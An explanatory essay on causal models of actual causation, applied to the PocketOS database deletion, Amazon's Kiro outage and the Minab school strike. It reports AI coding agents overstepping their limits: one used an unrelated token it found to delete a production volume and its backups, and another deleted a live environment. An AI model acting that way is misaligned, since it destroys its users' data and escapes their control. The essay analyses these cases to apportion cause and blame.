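# How the choice of causal variables decides who is blamed for AI failures

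## How does a causal model turn an accident into a verdict about causes?

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and the events that brought it about, whereas general causation concerns tendencies. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. The claim about David could be false even though smoking does cause cancer in general.

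After a crash or loss, accident investigators, insurers and courts ask about actual causation, meaning what caused that particular event, because the answer bears on who should pay and what should change. A leading formal tool for answering this is the causal model, which consists of a set of variables, the values each can take, and equations for how some variables depend on others. Somebody has to choose the variables. Two careful people can choose differently, calculate correctly, and still find different causes for the same event, which can lead them to blame different people, companies or machines. This problem often arises when AI systems fail, because one failure tends to involve a model from one company, agent software from another, hosting from a third, and a customer who connected them.

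### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small American company that provides car-rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud infrastructure provider, hosted the database. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) both give this date. Some reports give the wrong date, including Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which puts the event on "Friday, April 25", although the 25th was a Saturday.

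The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X that Saturday. He writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch (login details that did not agree). It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, the disk that holds a service's data. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The whole thing took nine seconds. The backups were lost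 too because, according to Crane, Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old, and on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental firms that could no longer find their bookings.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of learning of the problem. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), described the recovery as apparently complete and had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

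Several parts of the story rest on Crane's word alone: the agent's reason for deleting the volume, the claim that nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could do, and the "confession" in his title, in which the agent, when he asked it to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the command, the token and the immediate deletion. It differs from Crane's in stating that Railway did offer tokens with narrower powers, and that it held "disaster backups" at another site throughout, while the customer's ordinary backups only looked unavailable in the dashboard.

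The accounts differ on who was to blame. Crane called the event "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", and thought Railway's part arguably worse than Cursor's. Cooper, in his statement to Leib, blamed a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions, though he conceded that it had reached an old entry point that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. *Empty Pockets*, a column on The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, added a PocketOS failure to Crane's list because the company had left a powerful key unsecured and had no competent backup plan. Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security firm, told Hackread that the real question was why anyone gave an agent production credentials without a circuit breaker. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a machine-written entry in the incident monitor of the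 OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, attributes the harm to a single cause, the agent's "autonomous decision".

### Building the model

These commentators agree on most of what happened that afternoon. A causal model makes it possible to see where they part. Take the factors in Crane's account and give each a variable with two values, 1 if the factor was present and 0 if it was absent:

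- *A* = 1 if the agent sends the command to delete the volume.
- *T* = 1 if the token it found has the power to delete volumes.
- *C* = 1 if Railway's API carries out a deletion with no confirmation from a person.
- *B* = 1 if deleting the volume also puts the recent backups out of PocketOS's reach.

A fifth variable, *L*, stands for the loss. *L* = 1 means that on that Friday PocketOS lost every recent copy of its data that it could reach by itself. Railway later recovered the data, so if *L* stood for permanent loss, its value would be 0 and there would be no loss to explain.

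On Crane's telling, the loss needed all four factors. The equation for *L* is therefore

*L* = min(*A*, *T*, *C*, *B*).

The minimum of several zeros and ones is 1 only if all of them are 1. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) uses the same form for a forest fire that needs both a lightning strike and a dropped match. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, where the values on the right determine the value on the left but not the reverse. If PocketOS had lost its data in a flood, the loss would not have made the agent send a command.

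To find out what a factor contributed, the analyst performs an intervention: set one variable to a chosen value, leave the other equations as they are, and work out the result. On the actual Friday all four factors had the value 1, so *L* = min(1, 1, 1, 1) = 1. The model then gives these results for four separate interventions:

| Intervention | What it stands for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A* ← 0 | The agent stops and asks instead of deleting | *L* = min(0, 1, 1, 1) = 0 |
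| *T* ← 0 | The token works only for web domains | *L* = min(1, 0, 1, 1) = 0 |
| *C* ← 0 | The deletion waits for a person, who refuses it | *L* = min(1, 1, 0, 1) = 0 |
| *B* ← 0 | A recent backup survives where PocketOS can reach it | *L* = min(1, 1, 1, 0) = 0 |

Lawyers call a factor a but-for cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, states the test for causal models in two conditions. *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of *Y* = *y* if *X* and *Y* actually have those values, and if some other value of *X* would have given *Y* a different value. Every row of the table meets both conditions, so the agent's command, the token's powers, the missing confirmation and the fate of the backups are all but-for causes of the loss.

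So the model yields four causes but does not rank them, and choosing a single culprit requires something outside the model. The model also does not specify which party is responsible for each variable. For example, Crane attributes the token's powers, *T*, to Railway, whose token-creation page gave no warning of them. Abdelwahab replies that the right scope existed and that this token had the widest one available, although he grants that the page did not make the choice obvious. Both can accept that *T* = 1 was a but-for cause while disagreeing about who was responsible for it.

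*A*, *T*, *C*, *B* and *L* are endogenous variables, which means that the model's equations determine their values and that they can count as causes. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Here one exogenous variable, *U*, determines whether each of the four factors was present, through equations such as "*A* equals the first entry of *U*", and on that Friday its value was (1, 1, 1, 1). The context consists of the exogenous variables and the unstated background, such as the fact that PocketOS let an agent work on a machine where the token lay, or that Railway's servers were running. Nothing in the context can count as a cause, however much the outcome depended on it. A variable's range is the set of values it may take, which is {0, 1} for all five endogenous variables here.

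*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) defines a causal model *M* as a pair (*S*, *F*). The signature *S* = (*U*, *V*, *R*) lists the exogenous variables *U*, the endogenous variables *V* and the range *R*(*X*) of every variable *X*. *F* gives each endogenous variable a function that computes its value from the values of all the other variables. An intervention that sets *X* to *x* produces a new model, written *M* with the subscript *X* ← *x*, in which the equation for *X* becomes *X* = *x*. Like most work on the subject, the paper keeps to models without loops, in which the context (the values of the exogenous variables) determines the value of everything else. In such a model, an intervention changes only what lies downstream. For example, when Railway restored the data, it undid the loss but did not change the fact that the agent had sent the command.

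Halpern and Hitchcock argue that defining causes with a model that already contains causal information is not circular, because the model's equations do not record what caused what in a particular case. The equation for *L* describes what would happen under every combination of settings, so it would be just as true on a day when no agent touched anything. A verdict also requires the values that the variables actually had and a definition of what counts as a cause.

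### Two faults, each enough

Much of the law uses the but-for test as that definition. Halpern and Hitchcock call it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, in which one party sues another for a harm. The test works in the four-factor model because each factor was necessary. It fails in cases of overdetermination, where two or more factors are present and each is enough on its own.

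Suppose, contrary to the facts, that PocketOS had two agents at work and that both sent the delete command at the same instant. Move the token, the confirmation and the backups into the context, and call the two commands *A*₁ and *A*₂. Either command suffices, so the minimum gives way to a maximum:

*L* = max(*A*₁, *A*₂).

Setting *A*₁ to 0 gives max(0, 1) = 1, so the data are still lost. Setting *A*₂ to 0 gives the same result. Neither command is a but-for cause, so by this test no command caused the database's deletion. Most people would say that both commands were causes, or at least parts of a cause, as Hitchcock observes of the parallel case in which two stones hit a window together.

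Missing safeguards can produce the same pattern, though it is easier to overlook. Suppose saving the data would have required both a 48-hour delay before any deletion became final and an alert telling PocketOS that a deletion was pending. Both are needed because the alert would come too late if deletion were immediate, and PocketOS wouldn't know to use the delay unless it was alerted. If the host failed to build the delay and the customer failed to set up the alert, neither safeguard would have made a difference by itself, so the but-for test clears both the host and the customer.

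### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 to deal with such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. The Halpern-Pearl definition, in its various versions, is the most used formal test of actual causation. All three versions have three clauses, AC1 to AC3, and differ only in AC2. The modified version is the simplest to state.

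Let *X* be a variable or a set of variables, *x* the actual value or values of *X*, *φ* the outcome, and *u* the values of the exogenous variables. We write (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *ψ* when *ψ* is true in model *M* given *u*, and [*X* ← *x*′]*φ* to mean that *φ* would hold after an intervention setting *X* to *x*′. The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". Then *X* = *x* is an actual cause of *φ* in (*M*, *u*) if three conditions hold.

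**AC1** requires that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) ∧ *φ*, meaning that the candidate cause *X* = *x* and the outcome *φ* both occurred. PocketOS did not permanently lose its data, so nothing counts as a cause of permanent data loss.

**AC2.** There is a set *W* of endogenous variables outside *X*, with actual values *w*\*, and there are alternative values *x*′ for *X*, such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*\*]¬*φ*. This means that the outcome no longer follows when the candidate cause is changed and some other variables are held at their actual values. The analyst may choose which variables to hold. If the analyst holds none, *W* is empty and this is the but-for test.

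**AC3.** *X* is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of *X* satisfies the other conditions. This excludes irrelevant details from the cause. Without it, as Halpern remarks, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

Halpern and Pass sum up the definition as but-for causation conditional on some true fact. They illustrate the use of holding a fact fixed with a loan decision that an applicant's gender affects along two routes, through salary and through the lender's view of how reliable men and women are. If we hold the lender's view at its actual value and vary gender, any remaining change in the decision must come through salary. Holding a fact fixed also handles preemption, in which one factor brings about the outcome before a backup, also sufficient, can do so.

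In the PocketOS model, the definition adds nothing to the but-for test. Halpern proves that a single but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition, so all four factors qualify. AC3 also prevents these factors from being combined into a joint cause. For example, the agent's command and the token's powers count as separate causes because each passes AC2 alone.

The verdict changes with the two agents. Setting *A*₁ to 0 does not save the data, even with *A*₂ held at its actual value of 1, so *A*₁ = 1 fails AC2 by itself. Setting both commands to 0 gives max(0, 0) = 0, and the data survive. Neither command passes alone, so the pair is minimal. The cause is therefore the two commands together, and each is what Halpern calls part of a cause. The 2001 and 2005 versions also let an analyst hold variables at values they did not have, subject to a further condition that prevents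 abuse of this freedom. The analyst can then ask what would have happened had the second agent sent nothing. In that case the outcome depended entirely on the first agent, so its command counts as a full cause, and by symmetry so does the second agent's. The versions differ less than this suggests, because the things people ordinarily call causes often correspond, as Halpern notes, to parts of causes in his sense. Both agents still count as causes or parts of causes, as do the host and the customer in the case of the two missing safeguards.

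Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of a cause is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. According to Hitchcock, neither Pearl's definitions nor any later one matches people's causal judgments in every case. This matters less for the argument about PocketOS, because the rival definitions agree about but-for causes. The four-factor model contains only but-for causes, so the disagreement between Crane and Cooper does not come from the definition of a cause.

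### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

They disagree partly about who is responsible and who should pay, rather than about causes. In Hitchcock's running example, a child named Suzy breaks a window with a stone. Her throw caused the breakage, and we hold her morally responsible for it, but her parents pay for the glass because she is a minor. The throw, Suzy and her parents are each related to the broken window in a different way, and only the throw is related to it as a cause.

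A cause is an event or condition that makes the right kind of difference to an outcome. A person or organisation is responsible for an outcome if it is theirs to answer for. Blame is criticism, and how much of it is fair depends on what the party knew, what it should have known, and what it had committed to doing. Legal liability is a duty to compensate or accept a penalty, and it depends on contracts, statutes and duties of care. Causation is usually one factor in responsibility, blame and liability, but it seldom settles them.

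Crane's ignorance of the token's powers shows the difference. Whether or not he knew about them, *T* was 1, and setting it to 0 would have saved the data. His ignorance doesn't change the model, but it may greatly affect how harshly one judges PocketOS for keeping the token in a file, so it matters that only Crane vouches for it. Crane also presents the agent's "confession" as the agent "on the record". The Daily WTF objects that a language model can list the rules it broke because those rules are in the text it is working from, and that it would confess to killing Kennedy if asked the right question. This is a good objection, at least to treating the confession as testimony about why the agent acted. But the confession isn't needed to establish that *A* = 1, since Railway received the command.

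Crane conflated cause and fault when users on X accused him of blaming everyone except PocketOS. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that he replied by asking whether, if you pay for airbags and they fail to deploy because they do not exist, that is your fault because you had the accident. In a model of that crash, the driver's error and the missing airbag would both be but-for causes of the injury. The driver is still a cause, but the comparison supports a claim about fault, that someone who sold a protection should answer for its absence. Crane conceded the causal point in the same exchange: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." Whether anyone had sold him such a protection is disputed. He quotes Cursor's promise of "Destructive Guardrails"; The Daily WTF answers that Cursor's documentation spells out how little those cover once the agent uses another company's tools.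 The equation for *L* has no term for Cursor's marketing or its small print.

Legal liability is even further removed from causation. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. Recovering the data presumably reduced the damages the company could seek, but it didn't change what caused Friday's loss. The agent is a cause in every account of the event, yet it is the only participant that a court can't order to pay.

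### What the facts can settle

Even people who discuss only causes can disagree about which variables a model should include or which equations should relate them. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the choice of variables is to some extent subjective, and that there need be no single right set. Once a modeller has chosen the variables, they argue, the world determines which equations are correct, because the equations describe the results of interventions, which people can in principle check.

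Whether a confirmation prompt would have stopped this agent is a dispute about an equation in the model. The table rests on the assumption that a person would see the request and refuse it. But many confirmation prompts only require whoever is making the request to type the name of the thing to be deleted, and an agent that could find a token and compose a deletion command could very likely supply a name as well. Crane saw this difficulty and asks for confirmation "that cannot be auto-completed by an agent", such as an approval by text message. If the missing prompt is the typed kind and the agent would have completed it, then the true equation is *L* = min(*A*, *T*, *B*), and the missing prompt was not a cause because *C* is no longer in the equation.

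Engineers could test whether a prompt would have prevented the loss by rebuilding the set-up with dummy data, adding the prompt, and running the agent many times. The results might be mixed. Halpern and Hitchcock allow for that by assigning probabilities to models. If the agent got past the prompt in three runs out of ten, one could say that the missing prompt was a cause of the loss with a probability of about 0.7. The delay that Railway has since added to its API does not depend on what the agent types. It keeps the deletion reversible for 48 hours, and Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes.

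The Daily WTF also points to the missing prompt, complaining that most cloud providers don't ask programs for such confirmation. This doesn't change the causal model's equation, but if true, it counts in Railway's favour when assigning blame, because Railway did what most of its competitors do.

Facts can also correct the values of variables. Abdelwahab said that copies survived at another site, which matters to the value of *B*. Under the definition above, *B* is still 1, because PocketOS could not get at those copies without Railway's help. If *B* were defined as 1 only when no recent copy existed anywhere, its value would be 0. Railway's records could establish where the copies were, but not which definition should be used.

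People can also disagree about which variables belong in a causal model, and Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate this with a serious traffic accident. A traffic engineer blames the design of the road, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist the pub beside the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable. The four experts may agree about the result of every intervention and still give different answers, because they have included different variables in their models. The choice of variables still needs defending. A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused a crash must be able to justify the model behind the claim, and the other side must know what counts as a fair objection to it.

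Much of the disagreement over PocketOS is about which variables to include. The OECD entry in effect uses one variable, *A*, and Crane's post uses four. Varadarajan and The Daily WTF would add a fifth, *K*, for a production key stored where an agent could find it. With *L* = min(*A*, *T*, *C*, *B*, *K*), the stored key is a but-for cause like the rest, and it implicates PocketOS. Hitchcock's two basic conditions for a causal model are that it gives the variables their actual values and implies only true statements about what would have happened otherwise. If Crane's account of the afternoon is right, the models with one, four and five variables all meet these conditions, so we can't choose between them by checking the server logs.

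Three choices largely determine which causes such a model identifies. One is what to leave in the context. The four-variable model leaves the stored key there, so the key cannot count as a cause, and the company that stored it appears only as the victim.

Another choice is how finely to divide each variable's range. *T* has two values, but according to Abdelwahab, Railway had tokens for a whole account, for a workspace, and for a single project or one environment within it. If *T* had a value for each, an investigator could ask how limited the token's powers had to be for the data to be safe.

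The modeler's last choice is which alternatives to allow as replacements for what actually happened. Some theorists rank them with a normality ordering, from most to least typical or proper. The Daily WTF's writer tested Railway's tokens and found that even the narrowest could do anything within its one environment, including delete the volumes there. If PocketOS needed its token for domains in production, a narrower token of the kind Railway offered would still have let the agent destroy the data. A token that worked only for domains would have protected the data, but Railway did not offer one. So the token's scope was not a but-for cause of the loss if the model allows only tokens that PocketOS could have picked, but it was if the model also allows tokens that Railway could have designed.

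## What happens when a factor is treated as background?

The tests for causation change only endogenous variables, so they can never identify a factor in the context, such as the stored key in the four-factor PocketOS model, as a cause. In their forest-fire model, Halpern and Hitchcock assume that there is enough oxygen and that the wood is dry enough to burn. Suppose a fire needed a lightning strike (*S*), a dropped match (*M*), oxygen (*O*) and dry wood (*W*). The full equation would be *F* = min(*S*, *M*, *O*, *W*). Fixing *O* and *W* at their actual value of 1 shortens it to *F* = min(*S*, *M*), which gives correct results for any dry forest with air in it. There would have been no fire without oxygen, but the short model has no variable for oxygen, so only the lightning and the match can be causes in it.

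### The causal field

Philosophers described this choice decades before researchers wrote it in equations. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) considers a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit alone was not enough, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. A short-circuit was not necessary for a fire in that house either, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. Mackie proposes that a cause is typically an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together enough for the effect, although other sets would have been enough too. The flammable material also fits that description, so something further must explain why the experts name the short-circuit.

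Mackie's idea of the causal field, which he credits to the philosopher John Anderson, provides part of the explanation. The field is the set of cases an inquirer compares to find a difference between those where the effect occurs and those where it does not. For example, asking what caused a man's skin cancer may mean "Why did he develop it now, when he did not have it before?" The field is then the man's own life, and the answer may be a dose of radiation. The question may also mean "Why did he develop it when other men who were near the same radiation did not?" The field is then all the men who received radiation. Exposure doesn't distinguish the sick men from the healthy ones, so the answer has to be something else, perhaps an unidentified feature of his constitution.

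Mackie concludes that "A caused P" is usually short for "A caused P in relation to the field F". On this view, a doctor who blames the radiation and a doctor who blames the man's constitution do not contradict each other. He also thinks it is generally arbitrary whether a feature belongs to the field or counts as a possible cause, although "it cannot be treated in both ways at once". Speakers seldom state the field, so they can easily argue over an answer without noticing that they are asking different questions.

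The four experts on the road accident, whom Halpern and Hitchcock adapted from a 1958 example by the philosopher N. R. Hanson, are in this position. Let *R* stand for the bad road design, *E* for the driver's poor education, *P* for the pub and *H* for the break-up, and suppose the crash needed all four, so that crash = min(*R*, *E*, *P*, *H*). The traffic engineer takes everything about the driver and the pub as given, which leaves crash = *R*. The psychologist takes the road, the driver's education and the pub as given, which leaves crash = *H*. Both short equations follow from the full one, but only the engineer's gives a highway authority something to fix.

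One could list every cause instead of selecting some. Ladkin, writing about root causes, quotes the philosopher David Lewis on a crash that involves an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Lewis says these causes "act jointly". In a causal model, his approach means making every relevant factor endogenous. This is hard to dispute as an account of what causes are, but an accident report has to leave some factors out, as Lewis's own list does when it ends with "and more".

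### Causes and mere conditions

Mackie's view that the choice is arbitrary would give a court little help. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that ordinary people distinguish causes from "mere conditions" on principles that can be stated, and that judges rely on the same ones. Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992) sets out and criticises their view. According to Hart and Honoré, a cause must be either a voluntary human act or something abnormal in the circumstances. When an arsonist burns down a house, the fire also needs oxygen, but only the arsonist's act is a cause. When a car crashes because its brakes fail, the crash also needed a running engine, but the engine is a mere condition. Oxygen can be a cause if a fire breaks out in a laboratory that is supposed to be free of it.

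What counts as abnormal depends partly on who is asking. In Hart and Honoré's example of a famine in India, a peasant names the drought as the cause, while the World Food Authority names the government's failure to build up reserves. *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* (Dray, 1986) points out that they use different standards. The peasant compares this year's rain with the usual rain and expects little of the government. The Authority compares the government with others that have similar powers, and regards drought as frequent enough to oblige a government to prepare. Dray argues that there may be no value-free way to show which standard is right. If so, a view about what governments owe their people shapes the list of causes before anyone uses it to assign blame.

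Lipton doubts that abnormality is the right test. The sun causes a rock to warm and pneumonia causes an elderly man's death, though neither cause is unusual. The drought and the missing reserves would each help explain the famine even if both were the norm. Summers, however, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for both of Hart and Honoré's principles, abnormality and choice. These findings are compatible with Lipton's objection, because people may tend to pick out abnormal events and voluntary acts without treating either feature as a requirement.

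Hart and Honoré also hold that a later act can stop an earlier one from counting as a cause. In one of their cases, a defendant negligently left a lift shaft open. A lad who knew that the lift was not there posed as its operator and invited the plaintiff to step in. On their account, the lad's trick means that the defendant's negligence did not cause the injuries. Lipton replies that we would certainly blame the lad, and might not hold the defendant responsible, but could still say that leaving the shaft open was a cause. The but-for test supports Lipton's view, since a closed shaft would have prevented the fall.

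An AI agent that misuses an over-broad permission is in some ways like the lad at the open shaft, but the agent's command is not a human act. Under a literal reading of Hart and Honoré's rule, the command could therefore count as a cause only if it was abnormal.

### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, had an outage of Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, a Financial Times story (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), cites four people familiar with the matter who said the outage lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make some changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not required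 a second person's approval, which they normally would. One senior employee described this outage and another as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal in February 2026 that attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It added that the event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and had prompted no customer inquiries. The company gave the Financial Times a shorter statement, blaming "user error, not AI error". A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer was using a role (a set of powers that a user or program takes on to do a job) with "broader permissions than expected".

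The newspaper and the company also disagree about the second outage. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the outage had happened elsewhere in the company. Their accounts of the December outage differ less than the rebuttal suggests. In its post, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and Rosner-Uddin's story includes Amazon's point about permissions. The claim about the deletion and the 13-hour figure still come from unnamed sources.

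Let *D* = 1 if Kiro sends the command to delete the environment, *P* = 1 if the role it is using permits the deletion, and *O* = 1 if Cost Explorer goes down. If a narrower role would have blocked the command, as Amazon's explanation implies, then

*O* = min(*D*, *P*).

Both factors had the value 1. Setting *D* to 0 gives min(0, 1) = 0, and setting *P* to 0 gives min(1, 0) = 0, so the command and the permission are both but-for causes. Moving either one into the context leaves the other as the sole cause:

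| Taken as given | Equation that remains | Causes of the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | *O* = min(*D*, *P*) | Kiro's command and the permission |
| The command, *D* = 1 | *O* = *P* | The permission |
| The permission, *P* = 1 | *O* = *D* | Kiro's command |

An investigator who takes the command as given asks why the system executed it, while one who takes the permission as given asks why Kiro used it to delete a working environment. Both questions are sensible, and both short equations are correct.

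However, taking the command as given supports only the first half of "user error, not AI error". Amazon can show that the permission was a cause, but it can't show that Kiro's command was not, because the model no longer has a variable for the command. To rule the command out, Amazon would need a model that includes *D* and in which *D* fails the test. In the full model, *D* passes. It would be the same mistake to take the permission as given and conclude that access controls had nothing to do with the outage. The Financial Times headline names only the bot, but the story does not draw that conclusion.

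Amazon's position is more convincing as a claim about fault. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is an ordinary operation in cloud computing, and people sometimes do it in the wrong place. Access controls exist because operators make mistakes, so when a mistake gets through, it is reasonable to say the control failed. A company can also narrow a role's permissions right away, but it can't be certain what an agent will do. And if Kiro does ask for authorisation by default, whoever let it proceed without asking bears some responsibility for what followed.

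The argument for naming the agent begins with the same broad permission. Engineers often hold powers that would do great damage if used carelessly, and part of their job is knowing when not to use them. If this role had held its permissions for months without trouble, then its history is a natural causal field, and Kiro's command is what distinguishes the day of the outage from earlier days. A customer deciding whether to let Kiro work unattended needs to know about that command. Amazon sells Kiro to such customers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the other question, though this does not make its answer wrong.

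Both sides treat other factors as background. The equation has no variable for the missing second approval, yet Amazon responded to the outage by making peer review mandatory for production access. If a reviewer would have refused the deletion, the missing review was also a but-for cause. Rosner-Uddin also reports that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. When that target is treated as background, "user error" refers to an engineer's error. Making the target a variable would add the managers who set it to the people who might be blamed, although nobody has shown that the outage depended on it.

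### Could it have happened with any tool?

Amazon also argued that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is probably true, since a role that lets Kiro delete an environment also lets a person or a simple script do so. But what the permission made possible doesn't settle what caused the outage in December. Lipton mentions an owner who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York City. The owner's carelessness is a cause of the theft, and any passing thief could have taken advantage of it, but the thief who drove the car away is still a cause too.

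It would help Amazon more if someone else would have deleted the environment that day had Kiro not done so. No one has reported any evidence of this. Suppose, though, that an engineer was about to enter the same command and stopped only because Kiro had already sent it. Let *H* = 1 if the engineer deletes the environment. The equations are then

*H* = 1 − *D*

*O* = min(*P*, max(*D*, *H*)).

On the day, *D* = 1, *H* = 0 and *P* = 1, so *O* = 1. Setting *D* to 0 changes *H* to 1, which gives *O* = min(1, max(0, 1)) = 1. The outage would have happened anyway, so Kiro's command is not a but-for cause. This is a case of preemption. The Halpern-Pearl definition allows the analyst to hold *H* at its actual value of 0, because the engineer did not delete anything. Setting *D* to 0 then gives *O* = min(1, max(0, 0)) = 0, so Kiro's command counts as an actual cause. Kiro's deletion can therefore still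 be a cause of this outage even if another actor would have deleted the environment.

Amazon also told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Another of Lipton's cases best supports this claim. A driver speeds, slows to a normal speed, and later collides with a lorry at an intersection. If he had not sped, he would have reached the intersection at a different moment and missed the lorry. The speeding therefore passes the but-for test, but we would not call it a cause of the accident because, Lipton argues, it did not make an accident more likely. Amazon could say the same about the decision to use Kiro if another tool or a person with that role would have been just as likely to cause an outage.

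That would be a good defence of the decision to use Kiro, but not of the command to delete the environment, which surely made an outage much more likely. The defence also depends on how often agents and people make such errors. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It could test this by comparing how often agents and engineers with the same permissions send destructive commands.

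Amazon made a similar distinction in March 2026 about separate failures on its retail website. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this reference was no longer in the document by the time of the meeting. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that that incident's cause was "unrelated to AI". The company blamed an engineering team's error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far.

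According to the same statement, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) mentioned that advice in its headline. A causal model could include separate variables for the old wiki, the tool's advice, the engineer's action and the weak limits on damage. If the engineer would have acted differently without the advice, then the advice was a but-for cause. Even if the engineer would otherwise have read the old wiki and made the same mistake, the advice would still be an actual cause, because the engineer did not in fact do that. Kiro's command was an actual cause for the same reason in the example with the backup engineer.

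### The Minab school strike

Accounts of a much graver event, the missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, also differ in which factors they treat as variable and which as fixed. The strike took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, and killed more than 100 schoolchildren, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a continuing US military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. The Washington Post (2026) and Reuters (2026) reported similar information about the data from their own sources. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of late October, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) describes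 the role of AI as unresolved.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) focuses on the outdated intelligence, which it regards as evidence that the military failed to take all feasible precautions. Other accounts focus on human decisions. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials bypassed warnings that old intelligence needed rechecking. David Petraeus, a retired US general, told a conference that he believed a human had made the final decision. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven, the US military's AI-assisted targeting system, had recommended the school site. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter article, singles out AI in its headline, but its text says the unreleased review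 cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI.

All of these factors could have been causes of the strike. Even if a person made the final decision, as Petraeus believes, the software's recommendation may have been necessary for it. If Maven did recommend the site, planners using the same old data might have chosen it anyway. There isn't enough public evidence to write an equation for the strike. Investigators would first have to establish whether the school would have become a target without the software, and whether a fresh check of the intelligence would have removed it from the list.

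## How does the fineness of a variable change the verdict?

An investigator who has decided to include a factor in a model must still choose its range, the set of values it can take. For example, a crash report can record whether a car was speeding or how fast it was going. A variable's grain is how finely its range divides up the possibilities. Changing the grain can reverse the verdict on a factor, even when everyone agrees that the factor belongs in the model.

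Halpern and Hitchcock call a variable *X*′ a refinement of *X* if each value *x* of *X* corresponds to a set *S* of values of *X*′, so that *X* = *x* exactly when the value of *X*′ is in *S*. For example, if the speed limit is 15 metres per second (m/s), speed in whole m/s is a refinement of "speeding or not", because the car is speeding exactly when its speed is 16 or more. Refinement splits existing values in a variable's range, but a modeller can also extend the range by adding a possibility that it left out.

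### Two orders and a stuck door

Halpern and Hitchcock use a case from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer to show why a variable's range may need extending. A sergeant and a major both order some soldiers to march, and the soldiers march. They obey any superior officer, and if orders conflict they obey the one with the highest rank. Let *S* and *M* be 1 if the sergeant and the major, respectively, order a march and 0 if they give no order. Let *A* be 1 if the soldiers march and 0 if they do nothing. With these ranges, the officers' orders can never conflict, so the model cannot represent the major's higher rank. Its equation, *A* = max(*S*, *M*), treats the officers alike.

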